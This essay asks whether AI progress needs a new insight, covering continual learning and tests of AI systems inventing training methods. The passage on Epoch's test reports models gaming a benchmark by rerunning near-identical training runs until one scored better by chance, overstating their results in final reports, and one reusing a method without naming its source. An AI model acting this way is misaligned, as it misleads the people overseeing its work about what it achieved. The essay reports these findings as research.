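Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI had been in an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and was returning to an age of research. He thinks the basic problem is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but has a less impressive career than a gifted classmate who practised for 100.

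In March 2025, when he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun said that scaling up language models would never lead to human-level AI. He has since started a company to build systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the results of actions. On his view, language models may be the wrong systems to add a missing insight to.

These three men all expect a new idea, but they disagree about what it is. Their disagreement weakens the case for a single well-defined gap but hardly refutes it, since people who haven't found an idea may not describe it accurately. Each also leads an organisation that is betting on his own diagnosis.

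Continual learning is the candidate that comes up most often. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so the model can learn from the text in front of it but loses what it learned once that text is gone. Simply continuing to train on new material is risky because the changes tend to overwrite older knowledge, a problem psychologists identified in neural networks in 1989. A model with fixed weights can't improve over a year of work the way a new employee can, except through any notes it keeps.

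Epoch AI tested whether models learn from experience by having them play a complicated board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly. In July 2026 it found little evidence that they did (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Stronger models have come out since, so the result may be out of date. The test also covers only one game, but the game is a suitable choice because a person who played it repeatedly would almost certainly improve.

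Others doubt that this gap needs a breakthrough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that continual learning might not be a barrier, since broad training and a long enough working text could largely substitute for it. A working text of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. That is plenty for one project but not for a career. Developers can add searchable notes and retrain the model every few months. If such measures are good enough, which is an engineering question, many small improvements will close the gap, even though a single elegant solution may also exist.

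If someone finds a decisive new method, it could take effect faster than the transformer did. When the transformer was introduced in 2017, nobody owned the computers needed to find out what it could do. Companies now have enormous data centres, and they could use a new method within months if it runs on the same chips. This makes a version of Byrnes's forecast more plausible than the last decade suggests, but only if the method doesn't need a long period of tuning first.

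### Whether AI can find the next insight

AI systems might supply the missing ideas themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this, in which Epoch asked two AI systems to invent a new way of training language models after their initial training on text. Each system had 3,000 hours on graphics chips and no internet access. Their methods were to be judged against SDPO, a method that human researchers had published too recently for the systems to have seen. In SDPO, a language model receives feedback on a failed attempt, works out what it would have written with that feedback, and is then trained to write that without the feedback.

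GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, Owen and Bye estimated 15 percent, most of which seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their final reports, both models overstated how original and successful their results were.

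Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper also fell short of the original. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method from memory without mentioning its source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. This is a small version of Hanson's one-page test, and the result partly supports him. The idea behind SDPO fits in a sentence, but models that had apparently been trained on it still couldn't get the full benefit, so some of the method's value must lie in the details of its implementation. However, this was one test of one method, and a skilled human team might also have needed several attempts.

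The results inside AI companies are more encouraging. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed in interviews, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also describes METR's assessment that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

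A speed-up of that size would matter a lot if the many-pieces view is right. A hundred remaining discoveries would take ten years at ten a year, but a little over five at 1.9 times that rate. The speed-up may help less in the search for a single new principle. Agents are best at tasks with a clear measure of success, and nobody can write down such a measure for an idea they haven't had. If one insight is missing, the search for it could become the slowest part of AI research as the rest speeds up.
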